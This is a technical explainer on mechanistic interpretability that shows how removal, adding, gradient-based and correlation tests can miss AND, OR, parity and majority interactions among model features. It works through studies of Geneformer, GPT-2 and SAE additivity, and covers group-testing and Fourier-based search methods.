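Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the units with negative slopes "counterweights" because they always oppose the main signal. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of the response range, though the lines hold only for λ between −1 and +1. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the same pattern, all with negative slopes, and the other three remain unexplained.

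A component and a counterweight that partly cancels it have a superadditive effect in a removal test, even if neither is redundant. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 1 whenever the head is active, for a total of 2. Removing the head lowers the logit by 2, and removing the neuron raises it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 2, which is more than the sum of the single drops, 2 − 1 = 1. In an adding test, the head alone adds 3, the neuron alone adds 0, and the pair adds 2, so the effect is subadditive. OR gives the same results in both tests. Single ablations can distinguish the two cases, because removing a counterweight alone improves the output, while removing a dormant backup alone does nothing.

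### What the Geneformer study can and can't exclude

Confusing the two starting points can also hide gates that need all their inputs present together. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov grouped SAE features into eight triplets, each with features from layers 0, 5 and 11, then ablated every combination within each triplet in 200 cells from a leukaemia cell line and recorded the effects on SAE features in layer 17.

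Kendiukhov expressed each effect as Cohen's d, the mean change divided by a standard deviation, and compared the joint effect with the single ones:

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

A ratio above 1 counts as superadditive. The average ratio was 0.59 for triplets and 0.74 for pairs. Of 5,000 cases, each a downstream feature's response to one triplet, 4,703 were subadditive, 290 roughly additive and 7 superadditive. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that increases with the number of features, and concludes that the model has no gates that activate only when several features of a pathway are present together.

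The experiment is a removal test, and gates that need all their inputs are subadditive in removal tests because removing one input does as much as removing all of them. For an ideal AND gate, the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects is 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets. For purely additive effects it is 1. The observed ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 lie in between, so a mixture of additive and AND-like responses could produce them. OR-like redundancy would push the ratio above 1, because the single removals would do little. The scarcity of superadditive cases is therefore evidence against strong backups among these features, but it is almost no evidence against AND gates.

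Kendiukhov also reports that ablating the third feature adds almost nothing once the first two are gone, with medians from 0.006 to 0.184 across the triplets, and takes this as further evidence of redundancy. However, removing the last remaining feature would have the full effect in an OR gate, where it alone would support the output, and no effect in an AND gate. A small effect therefore fits AND better than OR, though it would also fit a third feature that never mattered much.

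Using Cohen's d makes the ratios even harder to interpret. A companion paper, Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), describes keeping a running mean and variance of the change in each cell. If the triplet study divided by the standard deviation of those changes, even additive effects would give ratios below 1. Suppose two features have equal effects that vary independently from cell to cell. Removing both doubles the mean change but multiplies the standard deviation by only √2, so the joint d is √2 times a single d, and the ratio is √2/2, or 0.71. For three features it is √3/3, or 0.58. These are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. However, the companion paper calls its divisor a "pooled standard deviation", which could instead mean the spread of the activations. In that case additive effects would give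 ratios near 1, and the subadditivity would be real.

Taking absolute values has a similar effect. If one feature raises a downstream feature and another lowers it by the same amount, their effects cancel when both are removed, so the ratio is 0 even though the effects are exactly additive.

Some of the subadditivity may also come from the SAE applied to the downstream layer. It keeps only the 32 strongest features at each position and sets the rest to zero, and no activation can fall below zero. This floor can limit reductions, which made up 80% of the significant effects in the companion paper's main Geneformer experiment. Suppose a downstream feature has an activation of 1, and each of three ablations would lower it by 0.6. Together they can lower it only by 1, so the ratio is 1/1.8, or 0.56. In an adding test, this feature would stay at zero until at least two of the three were present,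 but that requirement may come from the SAE's cut-off rather than from Geneformer's own computation.

The choice of triplets also limits the conclusion. Features in layers 0, 5 and 11 can act in series, so removing the earliest may already disable the later ones. In addition, seven of the eight triplets each came from a single biological pathway: three from vesicle transport, two from cell division and two from metabolism. If AND gates mainly combine different functions, as Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, these triplets are unlikely to contain them. The only triplet with features from different pathways combined DNA damage response with cell division, and it produced four of the seven superadditive cases.

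Kendiukhov's data could settle part of the question without new model runs. The clean run and the seven ablations give all eight values of the response function for each triplet. For example, the effect of adding feature A alone is the response with only B and C ablated minus the response with all three ablated. If these differences were computed from the raw changes instead of Cohen's d, they would show which downstream features need more than one of the three features to be present.

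## How an interaction can stay hidden from single and pairwise tests

Together, a removal test and an adding test detect AND and OR gates, but there are some interactions that neither test detects. The table compares three-way AND, OR and parity with majority of five, which outputs 1 when at least three of its five features are present and 0 otherwise.

| Function | Remove one | Remove two | Add one | Add two | Average single effect | Average pairwise interaction | Influence |
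|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Three-way OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Three-way parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority of five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

The "remove" columns show how much the output falls when features are removed from the full set, and the "add" columns show how much it rises when features are added to the empty set. The last three columns show the Banzhaf value, the mean pairwise difference and the influence, all computed with every background weighted equally.

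Suppose the output is 1 when at least three of five features are present, and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature changes the output only when exactly two of the other four are present, which is true of 6 of their 16 combinations, so the feature's average effect is 0.375. The pairwise difference is how much one feature's effect changes when a second feature is added. It depends on how many of the other three features are present: 0 for none, +1 for one, −1 for two and 0 for all three. Three combinations have one feature present and three have two, so the positive and negative values cancel and the average pairwise difference is zero.

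### What each test misses

Adding features to a three-feature AND doesn't change the output until all three are present, and removing features from a three-feature OR doesn't change it until all three are gone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, therefore recommends ablating components when they are active and also injecting high activations when they are not. This detects AND and OR, but the output of a majority-of-five function doesn't change when any one or two features are added with all five off, or removed with all five on.

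The single and pairwise tests miss the interaction because of how they compare results, even though their runs include enough data to reveal it. With five features, the tests starting from the empty and full sets cover all 32 combinations. Every set of three or more features gives 1 and every smaller set gives 0, but each test compares its result only with its own starting point, so it finds no change. With seven features, the same tests would skip the sets of three and four, and the output changes between those two sizes. The full and empty sets would still differ by 1 while all the single effects were zero, so a researcher would know that some interaction existed but not its order.

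A majority function over more features is harder to detect with tests that start from all features on or all features off. With 101 features, changing 50 or fewer from either starting point leaves the output the same. Yet the average effect of changing a single feature, taken over all settings of the others, is about 0.08, according to O'Donnell's formula for the influence of a majority, approximately √(2/(πn)) for n features. For an AND of ten features, the average can miss an effect that is easy to find with all features on. The average single effect is only 1/512, although removing any one feature from the full set switches the output off.

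Fitting pairs doesn't help with majority of five either. Single effects account for 70% of its variance, pairs for none, triples for 16% and the five-way term for 14%. Pairs contribute nothing because switching every feature between present and absent always reverses the output, which makes every Fourier coefficient of even order zero. A researcher who saw no improvement from adding pairwise terms to a model of single effects might mistake the remaining 30% for noise.

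With parity, by contrast, flipping any one feature always changes the output, but the single effects average to zero. The pairwise differences also cancel, because each is −2 when the third feature is absent and +2 when it is present. Of the three averages, only influence detects parity, so an interaction that is invisible to one test can be visible to another. In the other three rows, adding a feature never lowers the output, so influence equals the average single effect.

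### How averaging over prompts cancels effects

Researchers usually average a feature's effect over many prompts. Each prompt is a background, because it fixes which other features are present. In the film review, "never" raises the score by 3 when only "fails" is present and lowers it by 3 when only "impress" is present, so its average effect is zero if the two cases are equally common.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure this cancellation as

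1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of the |effects|

The ratio is 0 when all effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. Kramár and colleagues measured it for the IOI task in Pythia language models of several sizes and reported frequent cancellation, so they average the absolute values of their estimates. They also saw a few components that mattered only for one particular name, and averaging over many names makes such components look unimportant.

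Taking absolute values before averaging keeps noise from canceling out. If a component has no effect but its measurements scatter normally around zero with standard deviation σ, its average absolute effect is about 0.8σ however many prompts the researcher uses. Absolute values also discard the sign, so they don't show which backgrounds reverse the effect.

Effects can also cancel within a prompt. Automatic methods often sum a component's scores over all token positions, and *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that scores of opposite sign can bring the total close to zero. In the experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), signed sums kept 87–93% of the total absolute attribution. This suggests that the largest effects mostly survive, since they dominate the total, but a small component's scores could still cancel entirely without changing it much.

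Varied prompts can either help or hinder detection. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both of which promote country names. On a narrow dataset where both are always active, either might be enough to promote the country name, so ablating one neuron at a time could miss both. Prompts that activate only one of them would reveal its effect if the researcher analyzes those prompts separately.

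### Why correlation misses parity

Correlating activations with outputs requires no ablations, but it fails on balanced parity. If each of three features is present in half of the prompts, independently of the others, and the model outputs their parity, then the output is 1 half the time whether or not the first feature is present. Even when two features are fixed, the third still makes the output 1 half the time, so no single feature or pair carries any information about the output.

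An intervention changes one feature and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed, so it shows a change of 1 every time. Correlation compares different prompts, in which the other features vary too. For independent features, each present half the time, the covariance between a feature and the output is a quarter of the average single effect, so correlation misses the same interactions as the table's column of average single effects.

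In *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, Shamail and McWhite (2025) show the problem in synthetic data. Their target was the product of three features, which is equivalent to parity if each feature is either +1 or −1. They gave a predictive model the features one at a time, in random order. Adding the first two features barely reduced the prediction error, whichever two they were, and adding the third reduced it greatly.

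The correlation is zero only when each feature is present half the time. If each is present with probability p, the average single effect in three-way parity is (1 − 2p)². This effect is 0.64 for features present 10% of the time, as sparse features might be. A correlation test would easily detect all three features, but they would look like nearly independent causes because all three occur together in only one in a thousand prompts.

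### Gradients at a saturated gate

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component with activation a in the starting run and a′ in the other run, the estimate is

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · gradient of the output at a

A gradient-based estimate treats the network as linear around the starting point, so it is zero wherever the output is locally flat. Let u be the number of features present, out of three. An OR gate, min(1, u), is flat when all three are present, so gradients taken in the intact model miss it. This is why EAP finds neither edge of a two-input OR gate. A three-way AND gate, max(0, u − 2), is flat when no features are present, so gradients taken in the corrupted model miss it, as Chen and colleagues also conclude.

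Gradients can also miss effects that ablating a single feature would reveal. Suppose a smooth three-way AND gate outputs σ(10(u − 2.5)), where u is the number of features present and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With all three features present, the output is 0.993, and removing one lowers it to 0.007. But the curve is almost flat at u = 3, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.066, about a fifteenth of the true effect.

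Attention often works in this saturated range. An attention head compares a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from each token it can attend to, and a softmax function converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a tiny change in the query barely changes the weights, but replacing the whole query could move most of the weight to another token. Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among queries and keys in Pythia-12B, and reduced their number by recomputing the softmax exactly for each patch and using the gradient only for the later steps.

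Redundant tokens cause a related problem. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient for an attention score can be close to zero even when the gradient for the corresponding attention weight is large. If two tokens supply the same information to a single head, they back each other up like the inputs to an OR gate, so lowering one's score shifts weight to the other and the output hardly changes.

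Attribution patching can also miss a component when its direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4, so the true total is +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 25%, the estimated total is zero. To reduce such errors, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. In Pythia-12B, this recovered some of the neurons with the largest effects among those that ordinary attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects.

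Gradients have long been known to be weak measures of importance at saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) replaced them with differences from a reference input, so that importance could pass through flat regions. Another remedy averages gradients along a path between the reference input and the actual one. *EAP-GP* (2025) reports that much of a straight path can also lie in saturated regions, so it uses the model's gradients to choose each step.

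It is hard to judge whether a component's gradient is reliable by looking only at that component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the gradient's error to the nonlinear response of later layers, and found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and the curvature of the network's full response.

Using more prompts doesn't necessarily remove the error either. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a component's errors tend to recur with the same sign across prompts. In a small example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The paper used exact measurements on a few prompts to correct the averages for other prompts, which cut the error by 75–79% on a factual completion task.

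### Weaker and mixed versions

Trained networks may seldom compute exact parity or an exact majority vote, which is a serious objection to relying on these examples. Mueller concedes that when several causes contribute to the same effect in a network, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components active at the same time could each produce the same effect alone.

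Ma and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. The unexplained shares they found were often small, which leaves little room for strong parity among the features they tested. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the sum of single effects ranked unseen feature combinations with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and adding pairwise effects raised this to 0.996. But these tests covered only 16 features at one site. In a harder test, which combined steering directions on the question-answering benchmark MMLU-Pro, single effects reached only 0.587 and adding pairwise effects raised this to 0.779.

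Real interactions may be softened versions of the functions in the table. For example, a soft majority of five outputs σ(2(u − 2.5)), where u is the number of features present. Its output is 0.993 with all five features, 0.953 with four, 0.731 with three and 0.007 with none. Removing one feature from the full set lowers the output by 0.04, so the single effect is no longer zero. Removing two lowers it by 0.26, more than three times the sum of the single drops. Averaged over all backgrounds, the single effect is 0.29.

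Which of these effects a researcher detects depends on noise. Suppose each recorded response also has independent noise, unrelated to the features, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The researcher would need about 190 prompts for the 0.04 effect to be two standard errors above zero, but only about five if they removed two features at once or measured single effects on random backgrounds. The interaction is hidden only from a researcher who removes one feature at a time and uses too few prompts.

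A cut-off can hide an interaction even without noise. Mueller points out that circuit-discovery methods often start with continuous effects but keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold. A threshold of 0.05 would discard all five features of the soft majority, although removing them together lowers the output by 0.99.

A parity interaction can stay hidden even when single ablations find every feature involved. Suppose each of three features adds 1 to the output, and the output rises by another 0.2 when an odd number of them are present. Removing any feature from the full set lowers the output by 1.2, so single ablations find all three. But the average pairwise interaction is zero, and a sum of single effects explains 98.7% of the variance. With the same noise as before, the unexplained share rises to about 6%, and four fifths of that is noise. A researcher who tests this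 particular triple can still detect the interaction, because the three-way difference is 0.8, which is two standard errors above zero after about two prompts.

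## How many combinations there are, and when they need not all be tested

A three-way difference can reveal a hidden parity in a couple of prompts, but only to someone who already knows which three features to test. Among 1,000 features, the number of candidates grows quickly with the size of the set:

| Features in the set | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 |
| 3 | about 166 million |
| 4 | about 41 billion |
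| 5 | about 8.25 trillion |
| any number | about 10³⁰¹ |

In the Geneformer study, Kendiukhov traced the effects of 4,065 SAE features one at a time in 17.7 hours, or about 16 seconds per feature, using only 20 cells for each. At that rate, testing all 8.3 million pairs would take about four years, and testing all 11.2 billion triples would take more than 5,500 years. Kendiukhov tested only eight triples. A thousand machines could test all the triples in under six years, but the quintuples would take them over 800,000 times as long.

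Methods that list every combination become impractical with far fewer features. Butler and colleagues put the limit of one general framework for computing interaction scores at about 20 features, which have about a million subsets.

### Why no method works for every function

Suppose that f(S) is 1 for one unknown set of features and 0 for every other set. A run that returns 0 rules out the set tested and gives no information about the rest. As long as two sets remain untested, either could be the right one, so a method may need 2ⁿ − 1 runs to be certain. Choosing each set based on earlier results doesn't help, because every run returns 0 until the right set is tested. Random guessing doesn't help either. If all sets are equally likely, q runs find the right one with probability q/2ⁿ, so with 30 features, a 50% chance of finding it takes about 537 million runs.

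Assuming that each interaction involves only a few features isn't enough to avoid the problem. If no interaction involves more than three of 1,000 features, f still has about 167 million unknown coefficients. Each run gives one linear equation in these coefficients, so with fewer runs than coefficients, more than one function fits the results.

Every method that avoids testing all combinations must therefore make a further assumption about f. Adding or removing any single feature switches off the function in the proof, whereas trained networks are usually much smoother. An assumption is useful if it excludes such functions without excluding the interactions a researcher is looking for. For example, assuming sparsity lets SPEX search for interactions among up to five of 100 features with about 20,000 runs, although there are 79 million such sets.

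### Finding five backups by removing half the features

Group testing can save many runs when the right assumption holds. The idea comes from pooled blood tests, in which a laboratory mixes many samples and tests them separately only if the mixture is positive. Suppose that five of 1,000 features can substitute for one another, so that the output is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 if all five are removed. Removing any four of them changes nothing, and a researcher who tested groups of five one by one might need 8.25 trillion runs.

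The quicker search removes many features at once:

1. Flip a coin for each feature and remove about half of them. All five backups are in the removed half with probability 1/2⁵, so the output falls after 32 tries on average. If it doesn't fall, restore everything and flip again.
2. Once it falls, list the 500 or so removed features in any order, restore them, and remove only the first 250. If the output falls again, all five backups are in that part of the list. If it doesn't, at least one is further down.
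3. Keep halving in this way. After about nine runs, the search has found the shortest stretch from the top of the list whose removal makes the output fall. The last feature in that stretch must be a backup.
4. Keep that feature removed and repeat the search on the part of the list above it, until all five are found.

Five searches of nine runs each take about 45 runs. One extra run after each search, with only the features found so far removed, shows whether any backups are still missing. The whole procedure takes about 80 runs on average, but the first step depends on luck and alone needs more than 94 tries about one time in twenty. The halving is close to the best possible. If each run gives only a yes or a no, 42 runs can distinguish at most 4.4 trillion cases, which is fewer than the number of possible quintuples, so no method can always find the right one in fewer than 43 runs.

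The first step tests random halves to find a starting point for the halving that leaves half of the model in place. The halving could instead start by removing all 1,000 features, which also makes the output fall, and would take ten runs per backup. But many of those runs would remove most of the model, since the last of five backups is on average about five sixths of the way down a random list.

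That step takes far more tries in a more fragile model. If the researcher can remove only a quarter of the features at a time, a random selection will include all five backups about once in 1,024 tries, or once in 100,000 if the limit is a tenth. More backups also raise the number, since removing ten together takes about 1,024 tries even when the researcher can remove half the features at a time.

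An adding test, which ablates all 1,000 features and restores one per run, would find all the backups in 1,000 runs, because any one of them restores the output. But this works only if the model can produce the output with the other 999 features ablated.

Removing a random half of the features may not work as a test in real networks. The half will usually include some features that have no backup, and removing those lowers the output regardless of the five. A researcher could first remove each feature alone, which takes 1,000 runs, and then keep in place all those that matter by themselves. This doesn't protect against features whose individual effects are too weak to notice but whose joint removal does damage.

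The calculation also assumes a single interaction. The researcher can handle a second group of backups for the same output by keeping one member of the first group in place and searching again. Counterweights are harder to handle because removing one raises the output, which can hide the drop that the search relies on.

Noise is a problem because each halving depends on the earlier results. If 2% of readings are wrong, all 45 are right only 40% of the time. Taking the majority of three readings at each step raises this to 95% but takes 135 runs. The three readings need to come from different prompts, since repeating a run on the same prompt usually repeats the error. The random halves need checking too, because about 31 of them should leave the output unchanged before one succeeds, and any of those could be misread as a success.

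### What a researcher gains by choosing the runs

Group testing works because the researcher decides which features to remove. But much of the evidence about a network comes from passively recording prompts, the features that happened to be active, and the outputs.

The difference between choosing the model's inputs and relying on passive data is largest for parity. Suppose the output is the parity of an unknown set R of features, out of 1,000, and noise flips it in 10% of runs. A researcher can run the model twice on the same random background, once with feature i and once without. The two outputs differ 82% of the time if i belongs to R and 18% of the time if it doesn't. With 51 such pairs for each feature, or about 100,000 runs, the majority result has a more than 95% chance of being right for all 1,000 features at once, however large R is. Passive data with independent features practically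 never contain two records that differ in exactly one of the 1,000 features.

These pairs measure influence, which doesn't show how the features group into interactions. If the output is a mixture of several parities, the researcher needs the Fourier coefficients themselves. In 1989, Goldreich and Levin published a way to find them, though their work did not mention Fourier coefficients. According to *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016), Kushilevitz and Mansour extended the method to all real-valued functions of on/off variables and were the first to explicitly treat functions with more than one large coefficient.

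The algorithm takes a threshold θ and returns a list of sets. In the version given in *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021), the list includes, with high probability, every set whose coefficient has magnitude at least θ and none whose coefficient has magnitude below θ/2. The number of features in a set makes no difference, so a coefficient of 1/2 is as easy to find on a set of fifty features as on a pair.

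What makes this possible is a limit on how many coefficients can be large. The squares of all the coefficients add up to the average of f², which is at most 1 if the output stays between −1 and 1. At most 1/θ² coefficients can therefore reach θ, which is four when θ is 1/2. The algorithm looks for them by elimination:

1. Divide all sets of features into two groups, those that contain feature 1 and those that don't.
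2. Estimate each group's weight, the sum of the squared coefficients of its sets.
3. Discard every group whose weight is below θ²/2, since no set in it can have a coefficient as large as θ.
4. Divide each remaining group according to whether its sets contain feature 2, and continue in this way to the last feature, when each group has been reduced to a single set.

At most 2/θ² groups can remain on the list after any round. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) applies the algorithm to the activations of neural networks and compares it to branch and bound, a standard way to search a tree by skipping branches that can't contain a solution.

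The second step seems to require adding up an enormous number of unknown coefficients, but pairs of runs can estimate the sum directly. Suppose the algorithm has reached feature j, and U is the combination of the first j features that defines a group. Choose a random setting T of the later features and two independent random settings, A and A′, of the first j. Then

weight of the group = average of f(A ∪ T) f(A′ ∪ T) χ_U(A) χ_U(A′)

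Averaging over A and A′ cancels every parity that doesn't match U on the first j features. The later features are the same in both runs, so what remains appears twice in the product and is squared. The same runs can be used for every group in a round, because only the signs differ between groups.

With θ = 1/2, the algorithm has to distinguish a weight of 1/4 from zero. About 1,600 pairs of runs bring the standard error down to 1/40, which puts the threshold of 1/8 five standard errors from both values. That is 3,200 runs per feature, or 3.2 million for 1,000 features. A researcher interested only in pairs would do better to test all 499,500 of them, but 3.2 million is about a fiftieth of the number of triples and a tiny fraction of the number of quintuples. In the version in *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025), the number of runs grows only as n log n, where n is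 the number of features. Detecting smaller coefficients takes many more runs. By the same calculation, halving θ makes the weight four times smaller and multiplies the number of runs by 16.

A trained network can need far fewer runs if its coefficients are large. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) used the algorithm on TurboAE, a neural network that learned to encode messages so that a receiver can correct errors. The paper set the number of queries at 800, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. The estimate for one of the network's three blocks settled quickly, probably because that block computes a parity and so has one large coefficient. Another block had several equally large coefficients.

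Those inputs were bits, and any string of bits is a normal input for an encoder. Ablations are different because nearly all subsets of 1,000 features contain between 450 and 550 of them, so the Fourier coefficients mostly describe a model with about half its features missing. If such a model produces nonsense, the algorithm will still find the largest coefficients correctly, but they will describe that nonsensical output.

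### Learning parity from random examples

Finding the set R from random records instead of chosen runs is called learning parity with noise. Without the noise, this would be easy, because each record is a linear equation modulo 2 and ordinary elimination could solve for R from slightly more than 1,000 records. But elimination adds equations together, so the errors accumulate. If noise flips 10% of the outputs, the sum of 20 equations is right only 50.6% of the time, and elimination with 1,000 unknowns typically combines hundreds.

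The obstacle is computation. About 2,000 records contain enough information to identify R, but a direct search would have to compare them with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate sets. The search is shorter if R is known to be small. About 150 records can identify a set of three features among 166 million candidates, and about 200 can identify a set of five among 8.25 trillion. An ordinary computer can easily check all the triples without running the model again. For a parity of k features, the work grows roughly as n^k, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k.

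An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman handles an R of any size in less than exponential time, but still far more than polynomial time. Bangachev (2026) explains in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* that it is one of many attacks that look for groups of records in which every feature appears an even number of times. The parity cancels within such a group and leaves only the noise. The larger the group, the closer its combined noise is to a coin toss, so small groups are more useful, but random records contain few of them. A researcher who chooses the runs can create a group of two whenever needed.

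Cryptographers rely on learning parity with noise being hard, but nobody has proved that it is. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Li, 2026) shows that an algorithm that solves a small fraction of instances can be converted into one that solves almost all instances of a smaller, less noisy version. So if the smaller version is hard on even a small fraction of instances, the larger one is hard on nearly all of them. In September 2026, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still listed whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists as an open question.

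Soon afterwards, Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time. In November, Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) described a quantum algorithm, also discovered by AI, that breaks structured versions of learning with errors. That problem resembles noisy parity but uses arithmetic modulo a larger number, and its unstructured version apparently remains unbroken. Neither result gives a fast way to learn noisy parity, but both are reasons to be less confident that it is hard than researchers were a year earlier.

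The hard case also requires features that are independent and each present half the time, because when features are rarer, simple correlation can identify which ones make up a parity.

### Why a large AND stays costly

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds a parity of any size because a parity has one large coefficient, but an AND of k features has 2^k coefficients, each of size 1/2^k. An AND of five features has 32 coefficients of about 0.03, and an AND of twenty has about a million coefficients of about a millionth. The threshold θ has to be at least that small, so the number of runs grows exponentially with k.

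Even when a researcher already knows which coefficient to estimate, measurement noise means that higher-order interactions take many more runs to detect. If the noise in each response has a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 160 runs for a coefficient of a five-way AND to be two standard errors above zero. For a ten-way AND, it takes about 170,000 runs.

A random half of the features contains all k members of the AND only once in 2^k runs on average, and every other run returns 0. The difficulty therefore comes from the choice of backgrounds. The AND is easy to find from an input where all k features are present. Removing each of the n features in turn from such an input finds all k in n runs, and keeping 90% of the features at random leaves a ten-way AND complete in 35% of runs.

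Keeping most features doesn't help if the output also requires some features to be absent. Suppose the output is 1 only when ten particular features are present and ten others are absent. Keeping more features makes the first condition more likely and the second less likely. Keeping half is the best compromise, and it satisfies both about once in a million runs. If the twenty features could be anywhere among the 1,000, testing about 727,000 random halves gives an even chance of seeing the output change, and no other choice of sets could reduce that number below about half a million. After one success, another 1,000 runs, each changing a single feature, would identify all twenty. Each additional feature that must be present or absent doubles the length of the search, and when these requirements cover all n features, the function is the one from the worst-case proof.

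## Testing for synergy with random subsets and random orders

Finding out which features interact can take an enormous number of runs, but finding out whether any of them interact can take very few. Split the features at random into two groups. Draw two random settings of the first group, a and a′, and two of the second, b and b′, then run the model on all four combinations:

D = f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

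If single effects simply add up, D is zero on every draw, however many features there are. A model gives the same output each time it runs on the same prompt, so apart from rounding error, a single nonzero D proves that some features interact. The average D² also gives an estimate of the variance that single effects can't explain. A quarter of this average is between half and all of that variance, because a random split separates the members of a pair half the time and the members of a larger set more often. Rare interactions still take many draws to detect; for a ten-way AND, D is nonzero about once in 290 draws.

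A researcher can also choose the two groups instead of drawing them at random. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and 26 of them form the known circuit for the IOI task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, about 2.5 less than the sum of the two separate effects. Four runs per prompt, including one without ablation, were enough to reveal a large interaction between the two groups, though they don't show which heads cause it.

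Changing parts together matters because changing them one at a time can reveal almost nothing about an interaction. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* used the connection between two sites to predict which interaction single-site patching would be worst at detecting. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, patching both sites together made this interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching one at a time. The same paper tested two connected heads in the IOI circuit in all four combinations of changed and unchanged. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size, so connected heads don't necessarily interact strongly.

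### How much single effects leave unexplained

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), introduced by Ma and colleagues, measures how much synergy there is among a chosen set of SAE features. SAR₁ is the unexplained share reported in earlier sections, which is what remains of the variance of f(S) after the best fit with single effects. SAR₂ is the share that remains when the fit also has a term for each pair. The estimate for one prompt takes four steps:

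1. Choose the 16 most active features and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.
2. Draw 384 random subsets, keeping each feature with probability 1/2, and run the model on each.
3. Fit a model with single effects to 256 of the results, then fit a second model that adds the 120 pairs.
4. Use both models to predict the other 128 results, and divide each model's mean squared error by the variance.

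The last step uses subsets left out of the fit, because a model with 137 coefficients would otherwise look better than it is.

Ma and colleagues prove that when features are kept independently with probability 1/2, the exact residual is a ratio of squared Fourier coefficients:

SAR_r = Σ F(R)² over sets of more than r features ÷ Σ F(R)² over all nonempty sets

For another keep probability p, the general coefficients with the factor (p(1 − p))^(|R|/2) take the place of F(R).

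In three-way AND, single effects and pairs each account for three sevenths of the variance, so SAR₁ is 4/7 and SAR₂ is 1/7.

In a majority vote of five inputs, single effects account for 45/64 of the variance and pairs account for none, so the residual is 19/64 with or without pairs. If all the runs use a single prompt, differences between prompts can't add noise, so a large residual that pairs don't reduce must come from higher-order interactions or from errors in the fit.

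### Results from 18 settings

Ma and colleagues applied the method to three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours, such as subject–verb agreement and recalling facts. At one fixed layer per model, the median residual after single effects ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. Adding pairs improved the ranking in all 18 settings, from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. When the researchers picked the subset with the highest predicted response, its true response fell short of the best available by 2.7% of the range with single effects and by 0.5% with pairs added.

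Extra coefficients alone don't explain the improvement. In a control experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 triples chosen at random from the 560 possible. The pairwise model ranked the subsets better than the typical control in every setting.

However, a good ranking is weak evidence that effects add up. Ma and colleagues prove that a small residual guarantees few serious ranking errors, but a model can make few such errors and still have a large residual. For three-way AND, the single-effects model scores each subset by the number of features it contains. It correctly ranks the full set first, so it never reverses two subsets with different outputs, even though it misses 4/7 of the variance.

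The residual also depends on how the activation is divided into features. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 mixtures of them that had the same total and spanned the same directions. The original SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 settings, but the size of the gap varied. In Mistral-7B, the median residual was 2.2% for the features and 12.0% for the mixtures on subject–verb agreement, but 6.5% and 6.6% on comparing numbers. SAE features are therefore often better units than arbitrary directions for predicting combined effects.

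Interaction is usually greater when measured in earlier layers. For facts in Mistral-7B, the residual after single effects was 27% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. The residual fell between the earliest and latest sampled layers in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was copying in Llama-3.1 8B, where it rose from 20% to 26%. It also fell in eight comparisons for the mixtures, so part of the trend probably arises because less computation remains after a late layer.

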